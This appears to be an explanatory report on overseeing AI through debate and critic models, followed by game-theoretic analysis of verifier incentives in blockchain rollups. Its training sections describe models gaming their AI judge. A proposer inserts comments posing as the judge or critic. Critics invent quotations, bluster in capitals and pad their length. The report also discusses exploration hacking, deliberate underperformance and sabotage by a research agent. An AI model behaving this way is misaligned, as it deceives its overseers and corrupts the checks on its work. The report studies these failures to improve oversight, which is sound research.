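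People improved most, but they started with the least knowledge and could not look anything up. Even after the debate, they were less accurate than any of the larger AI judges had been before it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the AI judges had probably been trained on many of these facts. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

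In consultancy, a judge can become more confident without becoming more accurate, so a developer should not rely on how confident the judge feels. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, which defended the false statement in some sessions, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Debate moved 19 people from the false statement to the true one and 4 the other way, while consultancy moved 16 to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Similarly, in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

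Several judges may do better than one if they decide separately. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate after reading it did not improve people's accuracy.

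### False objections

A critic can also object to correct work. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that did not exist.

Elasky and colleagues found that false objections made up 0.8% to 1.7% of the critics' verdicts on puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. The weakest code critic objected to about one in six correct answers. Missed errors were the larger problem, with critics approving 22% to 53% of the wrong answers across the five pairings.

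Critics may raise more false objections about code because a mistaken account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run it. One critic left out a line that updated a counter and concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated its account. Running the program would have shown that it prints 3. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that the judge can test, such as a specific input on which the program fails.

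A critic that catches more errors is not always more useful. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had a Gemini model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and revise any solution that a reviewer rejected. The model got 52 right on its own. When it reviewed its own work, it caught 85% of its wrong answers but also rejected 35% of its right ones, and the score rose only to 58, a gain that could be due to chance. A reviewer from another model family caught 56% of the wrong answers, rejected 2% of the right ones and raised the score to 64. The weakest reviewer accepted almost everything, changing none of the 100 answers while doubling the number of tokens used.

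Self-review did little damage only because the model usually kept its answer after wrongly rejecting it. It rejected 18 correct answers and changed 3 of them, all to wrong ones. Tanveer calls the study a pilot. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and 16% of the replies from the reviewer from another model family were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so the results may understate how often it rejects answers.

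A critic's errors can accumulate when nothing checks its advice. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) describes automated searches for machine-learning models in which a critic's comments on each attempt shape the next one. A weak critic made the search worse. A critic's history can also affect its verdicts. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), an AI system that works on open mathematical problems, a critic that had followed the work accepted seven versions of an incomplete solution, while a fresh critic rejected all seven. On another problem, the critic kept rejecting a solution that human referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

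An objection that matches nothing in the answer key can still be valid, so someone should examine a sample of unmatched objections before counting them all against a critic. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) presents a system that looks for limitations that scientific papers fail to mention. Its developers examined 100 of its unmatched objections and judged 67 to be valid concerns, though they were grading their own system.

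Companies that use AI reviewers often choose to limit false objections even if that means missing more errors. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI made this choice for its code reviewer to keep developers' trust, and its programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says the system reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Both percentages measure how developers respond to the reviewer's comments, not how many bugs it misses. Trębacz also warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much.

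### Letting the two sides agree

Some researchers think opposition itself is the problem, because a debater with a fixed position has to defend it even after the other side makes a better argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let both models change their answers. Each model gives an answer and its reasons. The models then look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and then a weaker model gives the final answer.

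Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement resolution with debate on difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. They tested 12 conditions, combining three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two weak judges. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of those. Average accuracy was 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate.

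Since exactly one of the two answers was right, picking one at random would have been correct half the time. Debate therefore did not help these judges choose. When they were given independent arguments from both models instead, their accuracy was 57.0%. Always believing the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more than disagreement resolution achieved, but a developer would need to know in advance which model was better.

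The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only 11% to 26% of the questions correctly on their own. Both models in each pair knew much more than the judge, but the judge could not tell which was right, so it gained nothing from their dispute. Disagreement resolution avoids this problem by leaving the judge almost nothing to decide. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and a judge adopted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one of the pairs, debate did about three points better.

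The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Even then, they can talk each other into a mistake, and both had agreed on most of the wrong final answers. A dishonest proposer would have an easier task than in debate, because it would only need to persuade the critic. If the coding model convinced the critic that rounding down at step 700 was correct, the engineer would see that both models agreed and would probably approve the change. A developer can reduce this risk by recording the critic's verdict before the models exchange messages and sending the engineer every case in which the critic later changes its verdict.

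## Training the proposer and the critic against each other

The critic-judge test measures models as they are, but training changes them. Each model learns whatever wins the judge's votes. If the judge checks carefully, the proposer does best by being right and the critic by finding real errors, but either model may learn to exploit a weakness in the judge.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Each debater had to defend one of two given answers to a reading question, and half the time that answer was wrong. In later experiments, researchers let the proposer choose its own answer and test whether it improves at the task.

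### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen during training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, just as a new model might become more capable than the older one supervising it.

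Both players reason privately before they write, and the judge sees only the problem, the solution and the critique. Each player's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes on whether the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the shared model to make highly rewarded responses more likely.

To work out which responses deserve credit, the training program randomly picks the solution or the critique and samples several versions of it, leaving any earlier text unchanged. If one critique of a solution gets six votes and another critique of the same solution gets two, the model learns to write more like the first.

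The team used their answer key only to measure progress, mainly on problems they had held back from training, and not to set these rewards.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. It happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer with the judge but no critic. The proposer's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

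In one problem, a boss puts nine letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would come next and answered 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or might receive it later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The proposer also wrote that the critic could find no flaws, although this run had no critic, and the judge accepted the solution.

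The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores about 0. Suppose a proposer gets 75 of 100 problems right:

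| Judge | Right answers accepted, of 75 | Wrong answers accepted, of 25 | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 70 | 10 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Misled by the proposer | 74 | 22 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Misled by the critic | 20 | 1 | 44% | 0.24 |

The proposer's tricks barely change the judge's accuracy here, but they more than halve its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC falls just as far when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct work.

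### What the critic added

The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer when training included a critic. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A model that Kenton and colleagues rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. They put the probability that training with a critic gives a higher peak than training without one at 99.9%, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. They also had only four runs with a critic, three without one and one with the answer key.

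With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, whereas without one it declined after peaking. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

Simpler changes to the single-player game did not have this effect. Reward hacking set in faster when the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. Making the proposer write short numbered steps put its work in a checkable format, but that alone did not protect the judge, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

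### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To test a less capable judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge became unreliable sooner. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, falsely say that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its claims in capitals, and the judge often believed it.

With the weak judge, letting the proposer reply to the critique kept the judge's MCC higher and made the proposer nearly as accurate as it was with the ordinary judge and no reply. The judge focused more on the mathematics too, even though the proposer's replies also contained capitals and accusations. With the ordinary judge, a reply made no difference, much as Elasky and colleagues found for rebuttals between finished models. An extra turn therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the judge is weak.

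### The critic's share of the budget

About half of each training batch went to the critic, leaving the proposer half as many solutions to learn from. Kenton and colleagues also cut the shared model's learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Debate therefore took more training steps to reach its peak. The two roles may interfere with each other's learning because they share one set of weights, but using two models would double the memory needed. Training also becomes harder to program and manage.

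The developer doesn't keep the critic after training. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that only the proposer's first response matters at that point. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie if this produces a better proposer.

The reward did not encourage the critic to be fair. Its standard instructions were to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but it received no reward if the judge then accepted the solution in all eight votes. Late in training, it rarely agreed that a solution was correct. A critic instructed to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way.

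Some of the critic's objections were useful. In one problem, the proposer minimised an expression by choosing a value that no set of positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer. Other objections were petty, such as a complaint that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex.

Training the critic more may not help if the judge is the bottleneck. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed too rarely in response to its arguments.

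### A critic that wins by writing more

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques. The critic exploited the judge's preference for longer text by writing more and more. It soon won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The proposer learns nothing if the critic always wins. If the judge rejects every solution in all eight votes, right and wrong solutions both earn zero. The critic also has an advantage because it moves second and can adapt its attack to the solution.

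Developers can watch for this failure without an answer key by tracking critique length and how often the critic wins. If the proposer is right about 75% of the time, a reliable judge should give the critic about 25% of the votes. A much higher share suggests that the judge is rejecting correct work. Developers need a labelled sample to confirm this. If the judge is rejecting correct work, its MCC on that sample will have fallen and its false rejections will have risen.

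The remedy was to limit each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further the critic went over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

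A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can say in a few words that step 700 of the payment change rounds the wrong way, but it may need far more than 150 to explain an error that arises from several parts of the system working together. The limit does not stop bluster. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that critics still used bold type and capitals and called flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. A developer who wanted to keep such a critic as a code reviewer would have to test it again for false objections.

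*RLAC* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which the critic must name one specific check that the proposer's work is likely to fail, such as a test case. An external validator runs the check, and the critic earns a reward only if the work fails. For the payment change, the critic would have to name an amount that the new code rounds incorrectly. A longer critique would not earn it more, but the rule works only where a reliable validator exists.

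### Why other experiments came out differently

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy rose there too, but that the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques and reward hacking got worse.

A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse, because training doesn't strictly require accurate verdicts, only rewards that favour right answers on average. For example, if right solutions win two votes out of eight and wrong ones win one, the judge rejects both, but right solutions still get a higher reward.

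Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems used. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. But the two experiments also used different models and training methods, so the problems may not be the main cause. The unrestricted critics in the Gemini experiment exploited their judge, which suggests that restrictions on the critic matter at least as much as the problems.

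The research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper approach in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues. Instead of training a model, they sampled many responses and favoured the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. These samples let them compare how a proposer that submits the best of ten solutions does against an ordinary critic and against one that picks the most damaging of ten critiques.

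On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest made the proposer less accurate. Adding a critic counteracted this, but selecting the most damaging critiques had no further measurable effect. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while favouring the harshest ones helped little except on programming problems with rebuttals. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to generate several ordinary critiques than to optimise one.

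Stronger critiques did help on some programming problems, where the critic was barely able to find an input that made the program fail. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic miscalculated the true value as 6 and so missed the error. In a stronger one, it calculated 4, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being right. The true value is 5, because the first step always reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The program did fail on this input, but the judge had accepted a wrong calculation.

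| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
| Main debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Tasks | Harder competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Proposer's accuracy | Higher peak that lasted | Rose | Usually rose when a critic was added |
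| Critic | Mixed real and petty objections, under word limits | Learned spurious critiques | Gained little from optimisation |

The results conflict on whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, while Arcadia Alignment found an ordinary critic sufficient. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can discover a trick that works on every problem, such as writing comments in the judge's name, and a frozen critic cannot adapt to it. Sampling can only choose among solutions the unchanged model already writes. Arcadia's debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Arcadia tested only 28 questions in its main experiment and does not rule out a benefit from stronger critics.

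### What a safety case asks of training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument makes four claims:

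1. Training has brought the proposer and critic to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by adopting any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The Gemini experiment offers some evidence for the first claim. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%, with no clear sign of the two cycling through the same strategies. This suggests a local equilibrium, in which small changes no longer help, though a very different strategy might still do better. The team does not know why accuracy levelled off below the 77.3%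 that the answer key made possible.

A model could also prevent training from reaching the equilibrium by avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues consider it a major gap in their argument. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test by instructing the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. But an instruction is different from a hidden aim, and the team left learned misbehaviour to future work. Experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues suggest that weaker judges and longer debates slow the removal of deliberate underperformance.

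The second claim requires a protocol in which a debater gains nothing from obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind for this, but the Gemini experiment used one solution and one critique, with at most one reply. Its problems were also short enough for the judge to solve most of them alone, so it did not test arguments too large for anyone to check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a prover-estimator game with rewards designed to match the theory, and they still describe misaligned incentives.

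The second claim also depends on human judgement, or an accurate simulation of it. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones. All the judges in these training experiments were AI models. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used verbosity, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive. These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The effect of each technique on its own was too uncertain to establish. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one AI judge, so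 ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. However, training would also select for whatever sways the judge.

None of the training experiments tested the third claim. Buhl and colleagues propose debating the agent's answers and actions throughout its use and retraining it regularly, while Kenton and colleagues stop using the critic when training ends. Keeping the critic would require compute for as long as the agent is in use, not only during training.

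The fourth claim depends on how many errors remain. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as the setting allows. An agent that takes 1,000 actions before its developers reset it, with an error rate of 1%, makes about ten errors, so the argument works only if ten well-chosen wrong actions cannot sabotage the research. Even at its peak, the Gemini proposer got about a quarter of its problems wrong. Most of those errors were probably mathematical mistakes rather than deception, but Buhl and colleagues count any wrong answer as an error, and at that rate the agent would make about 250 errors in 1,000 actions.

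## Giving the challenger a reason to check

A critic that is still used after training has to read every change to the payment system, and most changes will be correct. If the critic belongs to an outside firm that earns money only by finding errors, the firm earns nothing during a long run of correct changes and saves money by not checking them. Once nobody checks, making a false claim becomes profitable. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

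### The two-player game

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, model the dilemma as a game between one proposer and one challenger. The proposer makes a true or a false claim. The challenger decides whether to check it, and a check always reveals the truth. Four amounts determine the outcome:

- **C** is the cost of a check.
- **R** is the proposer's deposit, which the challenger receives if it finds that the claim is false.
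- **L** is the challenger's loss if a false claim gets through.
- **U** is the proposer's gain if a false claim gets through.

Each cell below gives the challenger's payoff, then the proposer's.

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger checks | R − C, −R | −C, 0 |
| Challenger doesn't check | −L, U | 0, 0 |

If the challenger always checked, the proposer would never lie, and the checks would waste money. But if the challenger therefore stopped checking, the proposer would always lie, and the challenger would profit from checking again (provided C is less than R + L). So in equilibrium each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

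Let π be the share of claims that are false and α the share that the challenger checks. The challenger is indifferent between checking and not checking when πR − C = −πL, which gives π = C/(R + L). The proposer is indifferent between making a false claim and a true one when (1 − α)U − αR = 0, which gives α = U/(R + U). The probability that a claim is false and goes undetected is π(1 − α), or CR/((R + L)(R + U)).

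Suppose reading the payment trace costs 1, the deposit is 100, the challenger's penalty is 20 and a successful lie is worth 1,000. The first row of the table shows the equilibrium for these amounts, and each later row changes one of them.

| | False claims | Claims checked | Undetected false claims, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, R = 100, L = 20, U = 1,000 | 0.83% | 90.9% | 0.076% |
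| R = 200 | 0.45% | 83.3% | 0.076% |
| R = 1,600 | 0.06% | 38.5% | 0.038% |
| L = 100 | 0.50% | 90.9% | 0.045% |
| C = 10 | 8.3% | 90.9% | 0.76% |

### Why a larger reward may not help

R is both the challenger's reward and the proposer's penalty. Doubling it makes false claims rarer, but the challenger also checks less often, so just as many errors go undetected. Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. The proposer lies just often enough to make checking worthwhile, so a larger reward for the challenger reduces lying. The challenger checks just often enough to make lying unprofitable, so a larger penalty for the proposer reduces checking.

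Undetected errors are most common when the deposit R equals √(UL), which is about 141 here and lies between the deposits of 100 and 200. Halving the undetected errors takes a deposit of about 1,600. Mamageishvili and Felten give what they consider realistic values for a rollup: a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, the penalty is $100,000 and a thief could take $1 billion. Undetected errors then peak at a deposit of $10 million, so raising the deposit tenfold would make them about 8% more common. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, a short summary of the paper, nevertheless lists a larger proposer deposit among the ways to reduce failures.

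A reward that did not come from the deposit would work better. If somebody else added 100 to the challenger's reward and the deposit stayed at 100, undetected errors would fall from 0.076% to 0.041%. But a proposer who secretly controlled the challenger could then lose the deposit of 100, collect the reward of 200 and do it again.

Making checking easier, which lowers C, has no such drawback. A tenfold fall in C cuts the rates of false claims and undetected errors to a tenth, and a tenfold rise increases both by the same factor. The challenger's checking rate stays at 90.9% in either case, because C does not affect the proposer's payoffs.

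Even in equilibrium, the challenger loses an average of πL, or about 0.17, per claim, so it would refuse to take part unless it had other income or its own reasons to protect the system.

Economists model the same conflict, between police and criminals, as an inspection game. In this game, harsher punishment leads to fewer inspections rather than fewer crimes, which Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the strategic incentive effect. But people may not reason that far ahead. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran two laboratory experiments and concluded that punishment does deter crime.

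Players who learn by copying others may never settle at the equilibrium either. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who imitate more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies, and severe penalties make that strategy more likely to be crime.

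### Why more challengers can make it worse

Suppose several challengers watch the same proposer. Those who report a false claim split the reward, and each one that stays silent incurs the penalty of 20. In equilibrium, the chance that at least one challenger checks is still 90.9%, because at that rate the proposer is indifferent between making a false claim and not making one. But if a challenger expects to share the reward, false claims must be more frequent for checking to be worthwhile.

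With 12 challengers, each checks 18% of claims, which adds up to 2.2 checks per claim, compared with 0.9 for a single challenger. Yet the share of claims that are false roughly doubles, from 0.83% to 1.6%, as does the share that are false and undetected, from 0.076% to 0.147%.

In the rollup example, Mamageishvili and Felten print a failure probability of about 3.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for 12 challengers. That figure is the rate of false claims times the chance that somebody catches them. Their formula requires multiplying by the chance that everybody misses them, which gives about 3.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. With a single challenger, the probability is 0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, so failure is still almost four times as likely with 12.

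They recommend using as few challengers as possible, but more than one may be necessary because a challenger's computer can fail. If a lone challenger goes offline, every false claim gets through. If two of the 12 challengers in the payment example go offline, the share of false claims that get through rises only from 9.1% to 13.6%.

### Objecting without checking, and skipping the work

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) adds the option for the challenger to object without checking. In one example, the proposer and challenger put up equal deposits, a successful lie is worth 24 times the deposit, and a check costs 1/24 of it. A successful challenger receives half the proposer's deposit, and one that objects to a true claim loses its own deposit.

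Landis proposes an equilibrium in which the proposer is honest about 70% of the time. But if 30% of claims were false, the challenger would do best to check every claim, and the proposer would then stop lying. Solving the indifference conditions gives an equilibrium in which the proposer is honest 92% of the time and the challenger checks 96% of claims and never objects without checking. Landis's main conclusion still holds, because constant honesty and constant checking do not form an equilibrium.

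*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to machine-learning inference, in which a provider runs a model for a client and posts the output. An honest provider now pays C to run the model, while a cheat can post anything. False claims still occur at the rate C/(R + L). If B is the gain from cheating and S is the provider's deposit, the challenger checks at the rate (B + C)/(B + S). (The printed theorem has R + S in the denominator, but its proof gives B + S.) With the numbers from the payment example, the extra motive to cheat raises the checking rate only from 90.9% to 91.0%.

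In *TAO* (2025), another protocol for checking neural networks, the reward for a successful challenge exceeds the cost of making it. This gives a challenger a reason to report an error it has found, but doesn't account for the cost of checks that find nothing. If one claim in 120 is false, the reward and the avoided penalty together have to cover the cost of 120 checks.

### Planting false claims

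One remedy is to make sure there are always false claims to find. In the two-player game, the challenger checks every claim if more than C/(R + L) of them are false, which is 0.83% in the payment example. The proposer would not choose to lie that often, because it would lose its deposit every time, but Mamageishvili and Felten point out that the system's designer could post the false claims instead. The designer would pay out 100 on 0.83% of claims, or about 0.83 per claim, slightly less than the cost of a check.

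Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, built this idea into TrueBit, a marketplace for computation. They reasoned that paying people to check gives them no reason to check carefully, and that paying them for errors works only if they expect errors to exist. TrueBit therefore forces an error about once in a thousand tasks:

1. The party doing the computation commits to two answers, one correct and one incorrect, by publishing a hash of each.
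2. A random draw decides which answer it must present. The draw combines a secret number that it committed to earlier with data from the next block of the blockchain, so nobody can predict the result.
3. Challengers decide whether to object before they learn whether the error was a planted one.
4. If it was, those who objected share a jackpot, and the client receives the correct answer.

The jackpot has to cover about a thousand checks, because usually only one of them finds anything. If k challengers object, each receives the jackpot divided by 2<sup>k−1</sup>, so three challengers get a quarter each and the rest stays in the fund. This rule prevents anyone from gaining by posing as several challengers. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that clients would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation to fund the checking. For the same money, a client could hire several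 independent providers to repeat the job.

Planted errors fail if challengers can recognise them. Landis warns that if only certain proposers, such as those run by a blockchain's foundation, plant errors, challengers may check those proposers and ignore the rest. Planted errors can also measure how much challengers miss.

### Paying for proof of a check

A designer can also pay challengers for checking claims that turn out to be true, if they can prove that they did the work. Landis suggests hiding "Easter eggs", small rewards that only a real search would uncover. Mamageishvili and Felten describe a version in which a challenger cannot tell whether it must report until it has done the computation:

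1. The proposer publishes the input and a random puzzle, but holds back the result.
2. Each challenger computes the result and hashes it together with a secret number that only it and the proposer can derive.
3. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the challenger must post a short message. Otherwise it must stay silent.
4. The proposer reveals the result and can accuse any challenger that responded wrongly. If the accusation holds, the challenger is fined. The proposer gets half the fine, and the system destroys the other half.

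Let P be the chance that a challenger has to post, p the payment for posting correctly and c the cost of posting. Checking pays better than guessing if P(p − c + L) is greater than C, where L is now the fine for failing to post. If posting is free, the payment is 100 and the other amounts are as before, a challenger has a reason to check when it must post on more than 0.83% of claims, and a reason to join when that rate is above 1%, ignoring the interest it could earn on its deposit elsewhere.

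The system pays each challenger slightly more per claim than a check costs. Challengers then check every claim, and lying becomes unprofitable. The total cost is proportional to the number of challengers, so 12 would cost 12 times as much as one. Making larger payments less often reduces the number of messages, but the system needs enough money on hand to cover them.

Challengers can defeat the scheme by sharing results, with one doing the computation and sending the answer to the others. In *Proof of Diligence*, Sheng, Rana and colleagues (2024) found that the equilibrium favours this collusion when challengers can cooperate. Each challenger in their system signs its proof with its own key, which stops others from copying the proof but not from using the same underlying answer. The system therefore also rewards any member of the group who secretly reports the collusion. Because nobody can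 identify the informer, no member can trust the others enough to start colluding. The researchers ran the system on a test network with ten operators, but their argument that the reward prevents collusion is game-theoretic and assumes that each operator acts in its own interest.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops the planted errors and has several parties each submit an answer to the same task. None can get away with doing nothing, and a dispute begins if their answers differ. This is close to the refereed delegation of Canetti and colleagues, in which the client pays for the job more than once.

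### Penalties for silence

A system can instead fine challengers that fail a surprise test. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes such a test for rollups, called the Randomized Attention Test. The proposer posts a single hash that summarises the state of all accounts. A contract on the main blockchain occasionally picks one challenger, which must reply with the two hashes that combine to form the posted hash. A challenger that has processed the transactions already has both. If the reply doesn't match the posted hash, either the challenger or the proposer is wrong, and a dispute begins.

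With N challengers, a test on a share t of claims and a fine G, a challenger that never checks expects to pay tG/N per claim. It therefore checks if C is no more than that. Lee assumes that running a challenger costs $600 a month, or about $0.139 for each ten-minute interval between claims. For ten challengers and a fine of $498, a test on 0.28% of claims is enough, which is about one test every two and a half days. Each challenger would face one roughly every 25 days. (The paper prints 75 days, which corresponds to a monthly cost of $200.)

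A proposer might be able to manipulate the random draw to avoid a test when it lies. In Lee's model this does not help the proposer, because the tests on honest claims already give challengers a reason to check everything. Lee also assumes that a challenger cannot buy the two hashes from someone else or wait until it is selected to begin the computation. The response deadline has to be short enough to prevent such a late start and long enough for an honest challenger to reply.

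Conway and colleagues use a similar test for inference. In their example, running a language model costs $0.001, a challenger must respond 0.1% of the time, and the fine for failing to respond is $1. The expected fine exactly equals the cost of a check, so it would have to be slightly higher to make checking the cheaper choice. Locking up the $1 deposit and paying the occasional $1 transaction fee add $0.002 per request. That is twice the cost of running the model and doesn't include the challenger's own run, though Conway and colleagues call it very low.

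### Winning a dispute and earning nothing

These calculations assume that a successful challenger keeps its reward. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows how a dishonest proposer can take most of it back. The simplest way is to control a challenger. When an honest challenger objects, the proposer's own challenger objects too, and the proposer lets that one win first. If the system pays the whole deposit to the winner, the proposer loses almost nothing.

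A proposer without an accomplice can auction off a guarantee that one challenger's dispute will finish first. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Since the reward is worth nearly the same to every challenger, the bids approach its full value.

Suppose the deposit is 100, all of it goes to the winner, and the challengers' valuations are spread evenly between 97 and 100. With three bidders, the winner gains 0.75 on average. The proposer recovers about 98.5 from the auction and loses only 1.5. If a check costs 1 and there is no penalty for missing an error, a challenger that expects this auction has no reason to check.

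Lee finds that more bidders and a more generous reward both reduce the proposer's loss. But the number of bidders is limited, and Lee's condition for joining can overstate it, because it compares the winner's gain with the cost of taking part and ignores the chance of losing. If taking part costs 0.2, the condition allows five bidders, whose winner gains 0.5. Each bidder wins only a fifth of the time, so its expected gain is 0.1, less than the cost, and it should stay out. Three bidders would still take part, which is enough to save the proposer nearly its whole deposit.

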